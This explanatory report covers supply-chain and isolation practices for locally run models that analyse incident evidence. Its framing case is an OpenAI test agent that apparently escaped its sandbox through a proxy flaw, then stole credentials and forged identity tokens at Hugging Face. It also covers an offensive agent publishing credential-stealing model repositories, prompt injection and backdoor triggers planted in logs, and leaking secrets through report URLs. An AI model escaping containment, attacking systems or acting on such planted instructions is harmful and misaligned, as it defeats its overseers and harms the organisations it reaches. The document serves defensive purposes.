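# Delivering and checking updates for locally hosted models that analyse incident evidence

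## Why investigators run local models, and what an update contains

Incident response means finding out what an intruder did inside a computer system and repairing the damage. Investigators have to establish which machines the intruder reached, which passwords and keys were stolen, and what changed. Most of the answers are in logs too long for a person to read, so teams increasingly give part of the reading to a large language model. Some use a hosted model, which a provider runs on its own machines and offers over the internet. Others use a local model, which runs on hardware their organisation controls. Local models depend on developers who publish a model's weights (the billions of learned numbers that determine its output) for download, and models released this way are called open-weight. Running a local model keeps the evidence inside the organisation, but the organisation has to fetch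 the model and every later version from outside, and a bad version would run next to the organisation's most sensitive material.

### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026 an AI agent that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped its test environment and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, whose site many developers use to publish and download models and datasets. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes at length from Hugging Face's own reconstruction, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Much of what the agent left behind was misleading. Rob T. Lee, writing for the training institute SANS, describes a record full of the agent's monologues and stray benchmark code. The team could not tell that code from real rootkits (tools that hide an intruder's presence), so it rebuilt roughly a third of its infrastructure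 from clean images. Lee co-wrote the post-mortem he draws on and tells readers to discount his enthusiasm accordingly.

The responders first tried hosted models. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), they had to submit real attack commands and exploit payloads in bulk, and the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an incident responder from an attacker. The models were Claude Opus and Fable, both made by Anthropic, according to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a summary of Hugging Face's later technical report by the IT firm noze. A decoded exploit reads the same whoever submits it, and a provider has little to go on beyond the text and the account. Hugging Face added that it was not arguing against safety measures on hosted models. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, was blunter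 in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026), saying that responders cannot have their tools "refusing to examine malicious payloads or getting your account flagged" in the middle of an incident. Delangue has an interest in making this argument, because his business rests on open models.

The team turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Beijing company Z.ai had released in mid-June, and ran it on Hugging Face's own infrastructure. They used it to reconstruct the timeline, list the credentials the agent had touched and separate real damage from decoys. This took hours, where Hugging Face would have expected days. The hardest material was the agent's payloads, which it had cut into chunks, scrambled with a key and compressed, so a plain search of the logs missed most of the stolen secrets. ZenML's *Forensic Analysis of an Autonomous AI Agent Security Breach*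 (2026), a case study of the same events, reports that GLM-5.2 helped recover both the encoding scheme and the key, after which the responders found about four times as many secrets.

These are the victim's own figures, and the comparison with "days" is an estimate, since nobody ran the same investigation without the model. According to ZenML, the security team shut down the vulnerable component and cut off network access, and GLM-5.2 was used for the forensic work. A TechRadar headline incorrectly credited the model with stopping the attack.

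Sources differ on which copy of GLM-5.2 did the work. Hugging Face's disclosure names zai-org/GLM-5.2, Z.ai's original release, and so does the passage that Schneier quotes from Hugging Face's technical report, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). noze and ZenML, both summarising that report, name nvidia/GLM-5.2-NVFP4, a quantized copy in which the chip maker NVIDIA stored most of the weights at lower numerical precision so that the model fits smaller hardware. vLLM's deployment guide, *GLM 5.2*, puts the minimum graphics memory at 558 gigabytes for NVIDIA's copy and 1,786 for the full-precision original. The accounts are consistent if Hugging Face used the original's name for the whole family, as people often do, and the more specific name is probably the right one. The difference matters to anyone checking an update because the two packages have different publishers and different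 files.

Hugging Face advised other defenders to have a capable model that they can run themselves, vetted and ready before an incident. Lee gives the same advice and warns against relying on a provider's exceptions procedure instead. The SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* adds that responders should not assume their tools will work on real attacker artifacts. The vetting has to come first because a team that picks up a new package in the middle of an intrusion has almost no time to examine it. NVIDIA, for example, published its copy on 25 June, two weeks before the agent's first recorded action.

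Investigators had reasons to run local models before July. In *When Frontier Models Say No*, DeGrazia lists privacy, lower cost on large volumes of data, and freedom from the content restrictions and rate limits that providers set with the average user in mind. She teaches a course on the subject, but does not recommend local models for everything and grants that the leading hosted models are usually the best available. Another reason is control over when the model changes. A provider can change how it handles requests at any time. For example, TechRadar reports that Claude Fable 5 reroutes cybersecurity questions to an older, less capable model. A local model stays the same until its operator replaces it, but the operator then has to do the checking that a provider would otherwise do.

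### The update path and the evidence path

The update path is the route by which a model and the software that runs it arrive from outside and enter service. NVIDIA's copy of GLM-5.2 is an example. Z.ai released the original weights, and NVIDIA converted them with its own tool, Model Optimizer, and uploaded the result to Hugging Face. In the model card, the descriptive page that accompanies the download, NVIDIA (2026) instructs users to start from a ready-made container image of SGLang, a program that serves language models, then install a recent version of the Python library transformers and launch the model. Someone who follows these instructions relies not only on Z.ai and NVIDIA, which produced the weights, but also on Hugging Face, the SGLang project, the maintainers of transformers, and the registries that distribute the image and the library.

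The evidence path is the route that logs, files and other incident data take from collection, through the model, into storage with the findings. In the July investigation, it began in a rented code sandbox that the agent had taken over as its base outside Hugging Face. The responders retrieved the agent's logs from the sandbox and matched them against their own platform's logs. They gave the encoded payloads to GLM-5.2 and kept the resulting timeline, decoded commands and inventory of exposed credentials.

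Both paths end at the machine that runs the model. Anything that arrives by the update path can execute there, and anything that arrives by the evidence path is readable there, sometimes including passwords not yet revoked. Traffic can also leave the evidence side through the update path. OpenAI's test environment could reach the outside only through a package proxy, a server that fetches software for machines without internet access. The agent got out through a previously unknown flaw in that proxy, which Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, identifies as JFrog's Artifactory.

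### The parts of a model package

A downloaded model arrives as a model package, which contains the numerical weights and everything else the model needs. Some parts of the package are plain data, and others are instructions that a computer will follow. In the table, "runtime" means the software that loads and runs the model.

| Part | What it holds | What the runtime does with it |
|---|---|---|
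| Weights | Learned numbers, usually split over many large files | Reads them into memory and calculates with them; they are inert if the format allows only numbers |
| Configuration | Settings such as the model type and the number of layers | Interprets them; some settings can direct it to code |
| Tokenizer | A vocabulary and rules for cutting text into numbered pieces | Interprets it on every input and output |
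| Chat template | A small program that turns a conversation into the text the model reads | Executes it whenever a conversation needs formatting |
| Code | Python files for model types that the runtime does not yet know | Executes it on loading, if the operator allows this |
| Model card and licence | Text for people | Nothing |

NVIDIA's download page lists the format of the weights as safetensors, which stores numbers and a short description of their layout and has no place for code. Older formats built on Python's pickle mechanism can carry instructions that run when the file is loaded. A safetensors file can still contain a compromised model, because the numbers determine what the model writes. Someone who has tampered with the training can hide a backdoor in them, which changes the model's answers only when a chosen trigger appears in the input.

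A chat template is a program that came from outside, so it carries risk even though it is short and mostly text. Most chat templates are written in Jinja2, the template language the agent exploited in the July intrusion. Hugging Face's dataset processor evaluated Jinja2 expressions in configuration files that users had supplied, and the agent used one to run Python code of its choosing on a production machine. Willison quotes the line. Common runtimes evaluate chat templates in a restricted mode that should prevent this particular attack.

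An update can include code as well as the model itself. NVIDIA's launch command for GLM-5.2 includes an option named "trust-remote-code", which allows the runtime to execute Python files that come with a model. The option applies to every version, so an operator who leaves it in a start-up script also allows the runtime to execute any Python files in the next update, even if the current package contains no code.

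The runtime is separate from the package and consists entirely of executable code. New models often require updates to it. NVIDIA's card requires version 5.3.0 or later of transformers. The card of another quantized copy, *GLM 5.2 NVFP4*, requires at least version 0.5.13.post1 of SGLang, the first that recognises GLM-5.2's architecture. On NVIDIA's page, a user had to open a discussion to ask which version of vLLM, an alternative to SGLang, would run the package. An organisation that meant to replace only some weights may therefore have to replace a lot of software too. NVIDIA's instructions call for the "latest" SGLang image and set only a minimum version for transformers, so two people who follow them a month apart can end up running the same model on different software.

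### Digest, signature and provenance

A digest is a short fixed-length value that a cryptographic hash function computes from a file. The widely used function SHA-256 produces a digest of 256 bits, usually written as 64 hexadecimal characters, from a file of any size. Changing a single bit of the file produces an unrelated digest. Two different files would have the same digest by chance with a probability of about 1 in 2²⁵⁶, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file that matches a given digest. To check a file that has arrived, an operator computes its digest and compares those 64 characters with the expected value, however large the file is. Hugging Face needed this kind of check after the intrusion because the agent had gained write access to some of its source code. According to noze, the container images and packages the company publishes matched their expected digests.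 The check depends on the expected digests being authentic, and an intruder who can replace a file on a download page can usually replace the digest printed beside it.

A signature addresses that weakness by tying the list to a key. The publisher writes a manifest M, which lists every file in the package with its digest, and uses a private key to compute a signature s = Sign(private key, M). Anyone who has the matching public key can run Verify(public key, M, s), which succeeds only if someone with the private key signed exactly this manifest. The operator then recomputes each file's digest and compares it with the manifest, so one small signature covers the whole package. A valid signature shows that the signer had the key, but not that the signer was the publisher. During the July intrusion, the agent found a private signing key among the secrets of a compromised cluster and began issuing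 its own cryptographically valid identity tokens. Those tokens gave access to internal services and had nothing to do with models, but a thief with a publisher's model-signing key could likewise produce valid signatures.

Provenance is a signed statement of who made a model, how, and from what materials. Model cards already contain much of what such a statement would need. NVIDIA's card lists the base model, the version of the conversion tool (0.46.0) and the seven datasets used for calibration, which sets the scale of the lower-precision numbers. But a card is ordinary text that anyone with write access can edit, and outsiders often cannot check it. In its card, NVIDIA lists the underlying model's training data as "undisclosed" in every field, but answers "Yes" to whether provenance exists for all datasets used in training. Both may be true if the records exist but are unpublished. A signature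 would show that NVIDIA made these statements, but would not make them more complete.

### Three separate questions

Before accepting an update, an organisation needs to know whether the file is the one the publisher released, whether it is safe to open, and whether the model behaves well. The answers are largely independent, and much misplaced confidence comes from treating the answer to one question as the answer to another.

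Operators can check a package's authenticity with digests and signatures, but not by its name. Eigen AI Labs' *GLM 5.2 NVFP4* shares its name with NVIDIA's copy but is a separate conversion of the same original, and its card carries the note "Quality checks still in progress". The similarly titled card that requires a newer SGLang describes another conversion, which compresses a part of the network that NVIDIA leaves alone. Another account on the site reproduces the text of NVIDIA's card, but this does not show whether the weights beside it are NVIDIA's. Republishing and reconverting models is normal on a site built for sharing and need not be malicious, so an operator has to decide which publisher to trust before a signature can be useful.

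Whether a package is safe to open depends on its format, any code or templates inside it, and how the operator launches it. A genuine package can run harmful code if an intruder reached the publisher's systems before it was signed. A file of plain numbers from an unknown uploader may be safe to load but still be a model that no investigator should rely on.

Behaviour is the hardest of the three to establish, since it can be observed only when the model runs. NVIDIA reports five benchmark results for its copy, all within one percentage point of those for the 8-bit version it used as a baseline. The tests cover graduate-level science questions, scientific programming, following instructions, recall over long documents and customer service for a telephone company. The results are reasonable evidence that the conversion did little general harm. However, the tests contain no attack logs, and a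 backdoor activated only by a particular trigger would not change the scores. NVIDIA tells users to test further with data from their own use case.

For an incident team, a model that behaves well must also be one that will process the evidence. The hosted models in July failed because they refused to do so; nobody suggested that they were forgeries or carried malicious code. A new release of an open-weight model could introduce similar refusals even if it is correctly signed and safe to load. To find out, a team has to test the new version with some real attack payloads, on a machine that holds no live evidence.

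## Keeping the update path and the evidence path apart

A team that tries a new model against live attack payloads must do so on a machine that holds no evidence, and the machine that holds the evidence must accept only what the team has already tried. An organisation can meet both conditions by using separate machines, accounts and routes for updates and evidence everywhere except the model host, the machine with the graphics processors on which the model reads the evidence.

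### The whole route

An update begins at the fetcher, a modest computer that is the only one on the update path with internet access. Its firewall lets it reach only the addresses of the organisation's chosen publishers and the sites that host their files. A member of staff names an exact version. The fetcher downloads it, computes its digests, and checks the digests and signature against the publisher's manifest. It never loads the model, so a malicious package is unlikely to run there.

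The package passes from the fetcher to the staging area, which has no connection to the internet or to the evidence. Scanners search the package for malicious code. Staff then load the model and test it on invented cases and on attack payloads that contain no secrets. Loading may run malicious code that the scanners missed, so staff keep an untouched copy on a separate disk, promote only that copy, and wipe the test machine before the next package arrives. Otherwise, malicious code could alter the package after the scan or tamper with the next one.

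Someone, preferably not the person who fetched the version, then approves it and signs a new manifest with the organisation's own key. A one-way link carries the package to the evidence side, where a receiving machine verifies that signature, recomputes the digests and writes the files into the model store. Only the receiving machine can write to the store, and the model host has read-only access. Runtimes, container images and drivers take the same route, since an intruder could get in through them more easily than through weights.

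The evidence path begins when investigators gather logs, disk images and suspicious files from the affected systems, record a digest for each and lock the originals away. They make a copy that the model host can read but not change. The host writes the model's findings and a log of its inputs and outputs into the case file, and investigators check the findings against the originals. If results have to leave, such as a list of hostile addresses for another team to block, a person reads them first and takes them out by a separate export route.

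| From | To | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Internet | Fetcher | Allowed, from listed addresses |
| Fetcher | Staging area | Allowed |
| Staging area | Model store | Allowed one way, for approved packages |
| Model store | Model host | Allowed, read-only |
| Protected copy of the evidence | Model host | Allowed, read-only |
| Model host | Case file | Allowed, for findings and logs |
| Case file | Outside | Allowed by the export route, after a person has read the material |
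| Staging area | Fetcher or internet | Blocked |
| Model host | Internet | Blocked |
| Model host, protected copy or case file | Model store, staging area or fetcher | Blocked |

The paths meet only at the model host, and the organisation blocks any flow that the table leaves out. Governments have long applied the same default when they connect networks of different sensitivity, using equipment called a cross domain solution. According to the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Introduction to Cross Domain Solutions* (2025), this equipment blocks all information flow between the networks unless a rule permits it. Where those controls are weak, according to the agency, attackers can steal information, set up hidden channels, alter trusted data such as audit logs, and reach a sensitive system through a less protected neighbour. Incident teams use audit logs as evidence, so tampering with them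 can do as much damage as theft.

### Four ways the paths can cross

An attacker may have written some of the evidence, and data can cause code to run. The Hugging Face intrusion began with a malicious dataset. Hugging Face reports that the dataset used the template injection and exploited a loader that accepted remote code, and that both ran on a data-processing worker machine. From there the agent took control of the underlying node, collected cloud and cluster credentials, and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend. Investigators give their own tools the same kind of files, so every program on the model host that unpacks an archive, parses a log or converts a document has to interpret input that an intruder could have prepared for it.

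Code that escapes in this way threatens the update path if it can write to the model store, because it could replace the model with one that would read every later case. A read-only store confines the damage to the model host. If the team also rebuilds the host from a clean image between cases, the damage should not carry over to later cases.

Evidence can also influence the model without running any code. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's (2025) guidance on AI supply chains describes indirect prompt injection, in which a model treats part of its data as an instruction. An intruder might write in a log that a certain address belongs to the backup system and needs no review. If the model can only return text, it will probably produce a false finding. If it can run commands, it may delete files or search for passwords. Network separation does not prevent the false finding. Permissions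 on the host determine which commands the model can run, and the safest choice is to let it only read the protected copy and write to the case file.

Fine-tuning a model on case data connects the two paths. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on chosen examples, and past cases look like ideal examples for a model that will read future ones. But the training can store pieces of the cases in the weights. The Australian agency lists three attacks on such a model: recovering passages of the training data, establishing whether a particular record was in it, and inferring its general content. These attacks can work even when the model no longer has access to the original data. A tuned model is therefore evidence itself, and moving it to the staging area, a partner organisation or another client's case moves the evidence too. Attackers also wrote some of the examples, so training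 on them lets those attackers influence a model that will be used to look for intruders.

Removing names and replacing real records with synthetic ones reduces what an extraction could reveal, but the agency notes that these measures do not prevent extraction. A team that still wants a specialised model can train it on invented cases in the staging area, then send it through scanning, testing and approval as a new package. If only real evidence will work for training, the team has to keep the tuned copy on the evidence side and delete it with the case.

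Telemetry, crash reports and support files carry evidence out without anyone intending it. Telemetry is the usage information that a program sends to its developers. A crash report may include a copy of the program's memory, which contains passwords if the runtime has just read a stolen password file. *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), by the US National Security Agency (NSA) with American and allied partners, recommends logging a model's inputs, outputs, intermediate states and errors. This is sensible because a log may be the only sign that a model has begun to misbehave, but on a model host the log is also another copy of the evidence. It belongs in the case file, not in an ordinary central logging service that the whole IT department can search. When a supplier asks for a log bundle to diagnose a fault, the team can reproduce the fault in the staging area with invented input and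 send the resulting logs instead.

Shared credentials and removable media can defeat the separation however well the network is designed. If one administrator's account manages both the fetcher and the model host, an intruder who steals it from the fetcher can log in on the evidence side wherever an administrative connection exists. The credentials taken from the Hugging Face worker similarly opened several clusters. The Australian agency asks for separate management networks with their own authentication and auditing. *Security Architecture Anti-patterns*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), lists "management bypass" among the designs to avoid. The evidence side needs its own accounts, administrators' workstations and signing keys, none of them stored on the update path.

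A USB drive that brings in an update and goes back for the next one is a two-way link, even if the network diagram doesn't show it. Malware on the model host can copy evidence onto the drive, which then returns to the fetcher, a machine with internet access. Organisations that rely on drives can switch to write-once discs, or destroy or securely erase each drive on the evidence side. They also need a rule for packages that fail security checks. Under ISM Control's *ISM-1778*, an unofficial copy of an Australian government control that dates from March 2022, staff who import data by hand quarantine anything that fails a check until someone has reviewed it and decided whether to release it.

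### One-way transfer

The package proxy through which OpenAI's test agents escaped in July shows that a channel built for downloads can also be a way out. When a machine inside requests a file, this kind of proxy fetches it from outside. Every request carries some information outward, if only the name of the file, and the proxy has to run fairly complicated software that both sides can reach. In the design above, staff choose a version on the outside and push it in, so nothing on the evidence side has to send a request.

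The strictest way to enforce the direction is a data diode, a device that can carry data only one way. In a common form, an optical fibre has only a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other, so no software fault or stolen password can send data back. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) lists diodes and content filters among the usual components of a cross domain solution. A diode used for imports cannot also carry exports, so incoming and outgoing data need separate paths, as the New Zealand Information Security Manual's *Diodes* notes.

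Ordinary file transfer does not work across a diode because the usual internet protocols require the receiver to acknowledge what it gets. Engineers solve this with a protocol break. Nexor's *Secure Delivery of a Payload* explains it using two machines, called the catcher and the thrower. The sending system communicates with the catcher over a normal two-way connection. The catcher extracts the payload, here the model's files, discards the rest of the exchange and passes the payload to the thrower, which opens a new connection to the receiving system. An intruder may still break into the catcher, which faces the less trusted side, and from there corrupt the payload or attack the thrower. If data only needs to flow one way, a diode between the two machines stops the intruder from receiving any reply from the thrower, which makes an attack much harder to control.

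The sender receives no confirmation that the files arrived. Diode software commonly compensates by sending data more than once or adding error-correcting information, and the receiving machine detects any remaining damage when it recomputes the digests. At one gigabit per second, a 500-gigabyte package takes about 67 minutes to cross without repetition, which is usually less time than the tests take to run.

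An inward-pointing diode stops data from leaving but does not check what enters, so a malicious package crosses it as easily as a good one. The NCSC's pattern for safely importing data addresses the content of imports, and British government suppliers have followed it for years. Two of those suppliers describe the pattern, and both sell products that implement it. Everfox's *Implementing the UK National Cyber Security Centre Principles for Cross Domain Solutions* (2024) describes separate import and export flows, with hardware that enforces the direction of an import and adds a protocol break. Glasswall's *Secure UK government networks & systems* describes software on the outside that converts each complex file into a simple format and removes active content such as macros. Hardware then verifies that the result is well formed and that its contents make sense.

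An attacker can hide an exploit for the program that opens a file in many places in a complex format, and converting the file to a simpler format usually destroys the exploit. The converter handles hostile input and may itself be compromised, so the checker after it accepts only the simple format, which is small enough to check completely.

Model packages only partly fit this pattern. Converting weights from a pickle file to safetensors is the kind of transformation it calls for, and a checker can confirm that a safetensors file has the layout it declares. Checking whether the weights make sense is harder than checking a military message with fixed fields, where the legitimate values can be specified, because almost any value is plausible for one of several hundred billion learned numbers. The pattern would also strip out the chat template as active content, but a conversational model usually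 needs one, so the organisation has to review the template or write its own. Conversion changes the file's digest, so the publisher's signature has to be checked beforehand, and only the organisation's own signature can authenticate the converted file.

Conversion does not help with runtimes and container images. OPSWAT, another supplier, says that traditional tools find it difficult or impossible to inspect installers, disk images, container archives and firmware because they are large and opaque. Its solution is a closed area where staff can bring in such objects, examine them and destroy them if necessary without exposing production systems. The staging area does the same job for model updates.

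The NCSC published new cross domain guidance in April 2026. Digital Watch's *NCSC publishes new cross-domain architecture guidance* reports that the NCSC is deprecating its original import and export patterns and will replace them over time. The older security principles remain part of one of the NCSC's assurance schemes for now. However, Osborne Clarke's *Cyber security* (2026), a law firm's review of regulation, reports that the NCSC no longer recommends those principles for new end-to-end architectures, has set out six new design principles instead, and has promised template patterns for secure transfer. The reasoning behind transformation and verification still holds, but a team designing an update path now should not cite the old import pattern as current advice.

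The new approach suits model updates better. NCSC's *Cross domain approach and architecture* (2026) starts from the data flows an organisation needs, and treats the crossing as a pipeline whose successive functions build confidence in the data, rather than as a single appliance between two networks. Fetching, verifying, scanning, testing and approving a model is a pipeline of that kind, and no single appliance could do all of it. The NCSC intends the guidance for organisations that expect targeted attacks by people able to find or buy unknown flaws, and that would suffer great harm from a compromise. An incident team can usually tell whether it meets that description, since it may be working on such an attack at the time.

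### What governments have asked for

Most of the update side of the design has official backing. The earlier of the two main documents is guidance from April 2024, which the NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center wrote with two other US agencies and the cyber security centres of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It covers AI systems that one organisation develops and another deploys on its own premises or private cloud. The NSA and its partners write, "Do not run models right away in the enterprise environment." They want organisations to inspect imported models in a "secure development zone" and to use approved scanners for malicious code "if and when available". That qualification reflects how few such scanners existed then.

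Other parts of the 2024 text match later steps. The agencies recommend digital signatures and checksums for every artifact, hardened containers or virtual machines for running models, firewalls that admit only listed connections, and a full evaluation whenever a new version replaces an old one. They also advise being ready to return quickly to the last good version. They recommend storing weights in a highly restricted zone and preventing any privileged user from acting alone. Their stated reason is largely to prevent theft, because weights represent costly training. Theft matters little to an incident team using an open-weight model, which anyone can download, but the controls are still worth having because they also stop someone from quietly replacing the file.

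The newer document is *Artificial intelligence and machine learning: Supply chain risks and mitigations*. The NSA signed it, but the Australian agency leads it and first published it in October 2025. In a separate summary of changes, the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) describes the March 2026 version as a revision and expansion made with partners from Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. MLex's *Seven national cybersecurity agencies revise Australian AI supply-chain risk guidelines* (2026) lists quarantining and testing AI data before full adoption among the main additions.

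The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners ask organisations to validate a model when they retrieve it, to prefer file formats that cannot execute code, to keep a register of versions that staff have verified, tested and approved, and to test each new version before using it. They also note that checksums and signatures do not reveal tampering that happened before publication, and that the effectiveness of the growing range of AI security tools "can be hard to verify".

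The agencies advise organisations to quarantine external datasets on dedicated isolated systems, scan them there, and move them inside only after they pass. The separate chapter on models does not repeat this advice, so applying it to model packages is an inference. It is an easy one to make, because the 2024 guidance already recommends an isolated zone for models and a package normally contains more executable material than a dataset.

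Neither text describes separate paths for updates and evidence. The one-way import comes from cross domain practice. The read-only store and the ban on moving anything from the evidence side back to the staging area both follow from least privilege, the rule that a program should have only the permissions its task requires. The agencies describe how attackers extract training data and suggest making the data less sensitive, but they do not forbid fine-tuning on it. They also do not discuss a model that reads an intruder's own files, where the input is hostile by default. An organisation that adopts the whole design can cite the governments' guidance for isolation, scanning, verification, testing, version control and separate administration, but has to justify the other parts by reasoning.

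### The case against separation

Separating the two paths is expensive, and for a large model the expense is mostly hardware, because testing the model requires a machine as powerful as the one that runs it. Even NVIDIA's quantized copy of GLM-5.2 needs a large server, so a staging area able to run it costs about as much as the model host. A small team can instead use one machine for both jobs. Between cases, staff disconnect it from the evidence store, wipe it, test the new package, wipe it again and reload the approved version. This avoids buying a second machine but weakens the separation, because malicious code in a graphics processor's firmware could survive the wiping. The Australian agency names accelerators' drivers and firmware as an added point of attack. The team also cannot test an update while an incident is under way.

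With a smaller model, a good workstation could serve as the staging area. A commenter under Hugging Face's disclosure asked whether a model with 27 billion parameters would be enough for defenders who cannot afford a large server, but it is uncertain whether such a model would find the same things. A small team can also carry packages between the two sides on removable media, with the precautions above, instead of buying a diode. Logiq, a consultancy, lists multiple scanning engines, quarantine, manual inspection and testing in a separate environment among the possible controls on imports, and says that the choice should reflect the type of data and the harm a successful attack could do. Carrying packages by hand saves money, but somebody has to follow the procedure every time, even in the middle of the night during an intrusion.

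Delay is a more serious objection, because every stage that holds back a bad update also holds back a repair. The NCSC counts "the un-patchable system" among its anti-patterns. The pressure to patch is also growing, and NCSC's *Preparing for a 'vulnerability patch wave'*, published on 1 May 2026, told organisations to prepare for a wave of patches. For most flaws, a host with no internet connection can wait to some extent, because an attacker has no direct way to reach it. It can't wait for a repair to an archive unpacker or a log parser, because the attacker's files reach those programs through the evidence.

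It is sensible to vary the checks by type of update. A security fix for a parser or runtime can go through signature checks, a scan and a short functional test within a day, while a new set of weights, which is rarely urgent, waits for the full behavioural tests. One-way transfer need not be the cause of delay. Nexor's *Importing Patches to a Secure Network* describes a UK government agency that brings in its patches through a diode. The case shows that the method is practical, but Nexor sells the diode and gives no figures for speed.

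People also disagree about how physical the separation has to be. Logical separation uses firewalls, virtual machines and access rules on shared equipment, so it is cheap and easy to change. Nexor argues that nobody can show that a firewall prevents every flow out of a secure network, and that air gaps, where no connection exists and people carry the data, are labour-intensive and prone to poor practice. Nexor makes diodes and can be expected to criticise both alternatives, but the July intrusion supports its point about shared equipment. The agent broke out of one processing worker and gained control of the node beneath it. For most teams, a reasonable compromise is to put the model host on its own physical machine, use a diode or carefully handled write-once media for imports, and accept logical separation inside the staging area, where a failure exposes no evidence.

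The most serious objection to separating the two paths is that a bad model still reads the evidence. If tampered weights pass every check, the one-way link delivers them like any other update, and the read-only store then protects them from interference. Separation cannot correct this, but it can limit the consequences, mainly by blocking outbound traffic.

Malicious code in a package usually needs to contact its operator to fetch further tools, receive commands or send back what it finds. On a host that is blocked from making outside connections, it can do none of these directly, so even if it reads every password in the protected copy, it cannot send them to its operator. Attempted connections also serve as an alarm. A model host has no legitimate reason to open an outside connection, so any attempt deserves investigation. Neither the block nor the alarm depends on recognising the malware,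 and the block works even against a flaw that nobody has discovered yet.

Blocking an attacker's commands to the model is harder than stopping stolen data from leaving. An attacker who has planted a backdoor in the weights can trigger it with a single string in a web server's log, because the attacker writes part of the evidence the model reads. The model might then leave out a compromised machine, or describe the theft of a database as routine maintenance. This attack can succeed without any data leaving, and the harm comes later, when the responders close the case with the intruder still inside the network.

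The findings themselves are the one remaining way for stolen data to get out. A model, or code running beside it, could hide a password in a web address within a report. If an investigator exported the report and opened it on an ordinary office computer, a program there might automatically load the address to display an image, sending the password with the request. Exporting the report as plain text, with links and images removed, prevents this. A person reading the report can catch obvious leaks but probably not a secret encoded in the choice of words, although this method carries little data and the attacker would still have to obtain the report.

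## Attacks on the publishers, hubs and tools that deliver updates

The fetcher downloads whatever package a member of staff names. An attacker who gets staff to choose the wrong name, or who changes the files published under the right name, can put a malicious package into the staging area without breaking into the organisation's network. Attackers used these methods against users of AI software repeatedly in 2026, usually to steal passwords and keys. The known targets were developers, but incident teams fetch their models and software from the same places.

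### Look-alike publishers

In late April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, an open-weight model that finds and removes personal information in text. An incident team might well want it to clean evidence before sharing it. The genuine model is at openai/privacy-filter on Hugging Face. On 7 May the security company HiddenLayer found malicious code in a repository (the set of files behind a model's page) called Open-OSS/privacy-filter, which had reached first place on the site's trending list. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), its model card was copied almost word for word from OpenAI's, including the link to OpenAI's documentation. The only difference was an instruction to run a script.

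The script printed fake training output and then called a function named "_verify_checksum_integrity". Despite its name, this function turned off certificate checking, fetched a command from a public text-sharing site and ran it. On Windows, the command started a series of downloads that led to a program that collected browser passwords, session cookies, cryptocurrency wallets and other sensitive files. On Linux and macOS, the command failed without an error message.

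Because the command was on another site, the attacker could change the malware without changing any file in the repository. A user could have pinned the version, confirmed every digest and still run different code from one day to the next. A trial in the staging area would probably have shown nothing, since the staging area has no internet connection and the script hid its own failures. The final program also checked for virtual machines and debuggers, which analysts often use to study malware.

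Pinning publisher identities would have stopped this attack. To do this, the organisation lists the exact accounts from which it accepts models, taking each name from the publisher's own website, and configures the fetcher to refuse all others. However convincing the model card was, the fetcher would have refused the download because "Open-OSS" would not have been on the list.

The repository recorded about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours, and HiddenLayer considers both figures "almost certainly artificially inflated". Of the 667 accounts that liked it, 504 had names made of a first name, a last name and three digits, 153 had names made of an adjective, a noun and four digits, and ten fit neither pattern. HiddenLayer does not break down the downloads in this way, so the number of real victims is unknown.

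Download counts are poor evidence of safety because a program can easily request the same file thousands of times. Trending lists make this worse by drawing attention to new packages before many people have examined them. Even a count of genuine downloads is weak evidence that an update is safe, because it reflects downloads of earlier versions. In March, attackers poisoned LiteLLM, a Python package with millions of genuine installations a week.

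HiddenLayer also found nearly the same script in six repositories under another account, anthfu. One was named DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and several had names like those of quantized copies of well-known models. Outsiders often publish such copies, so an unfamiliar account name raises little suspicion. A team that needs a quantized copy has to add a specific publisher of such copies to its list or do the conversion itself.

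An AI agent can now produce such repositories. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises research by JFrog, the maker of Artifactory. On 24 November 2026 a new account published "llama-3.2-1b-tuned", a supposed model whose configuration pointed the runtime to the attacker's Python files. Anyone who loaded it with the "trust-remote-code" option would have run those files before the runtime read any weights. The code collected passwords and access tokens from the machine and uploaded them to the attacker's Hugging Face repository.

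JFrog attributes the campaign with high confidence to ARTEX, an AI agent for offensive hacking, which was running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The attribution rests on data that the agent leaked by mistake. Fourteen seconds after the upload, it tested the package on its own machine, and the package published the agent's API key, database password and list of tasks. Nobody has identified the person directing the agent. Five hours after the first upload, the same account, under a new name, published a second model that contained no weights, and Hugging Face displayed no warning. JFrog found no sign of a real victim in the stolen data.

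Sending stolen data to Hugging Face weakens a common defence, the firewall that allows connections only to listed addresses. The list must include Hugging Face if the fetcher is to download models from it, and data can leave by the same address. Satou (2026), in *js-logger-pack Operator Turns Hugging Face into a Malware CDN and Exfiltration Backend*, had already described another attacker who stored stolen data in private datasets on the site. ThreatRoundup recommends blocking the web requests that add files to a repository, but the rule that the fetcher never loads a model is a stronger protection. A list of approved publishers would also have kept this package out, since no one had any reason to approve an account created for the campaign.

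### Reused account names

Someone else can take over the name of an approved model. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025), from Unit 42, the threat research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes how this could happen on Hugging Face. A model's address there consists of the account name and the model name. When a publisher deleted its account, the site made the account name available again. Anyone could then register it, create a model with the old model name and receive requests meant for the original.

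If the publisher deletes everything, downloads fail for a while and users may notice. A transfer is harder to spot because downloads are never interrupted. Suppose one company buys another, moves its models to a new account and deletes the old one. Hugging Face redirects requests from the old address to the new one, so existing software keeps working and nobody has a reason to update it. When an attacker registers the old name and uploads a model, the redirection stops and the old address delivers the attacker's files.

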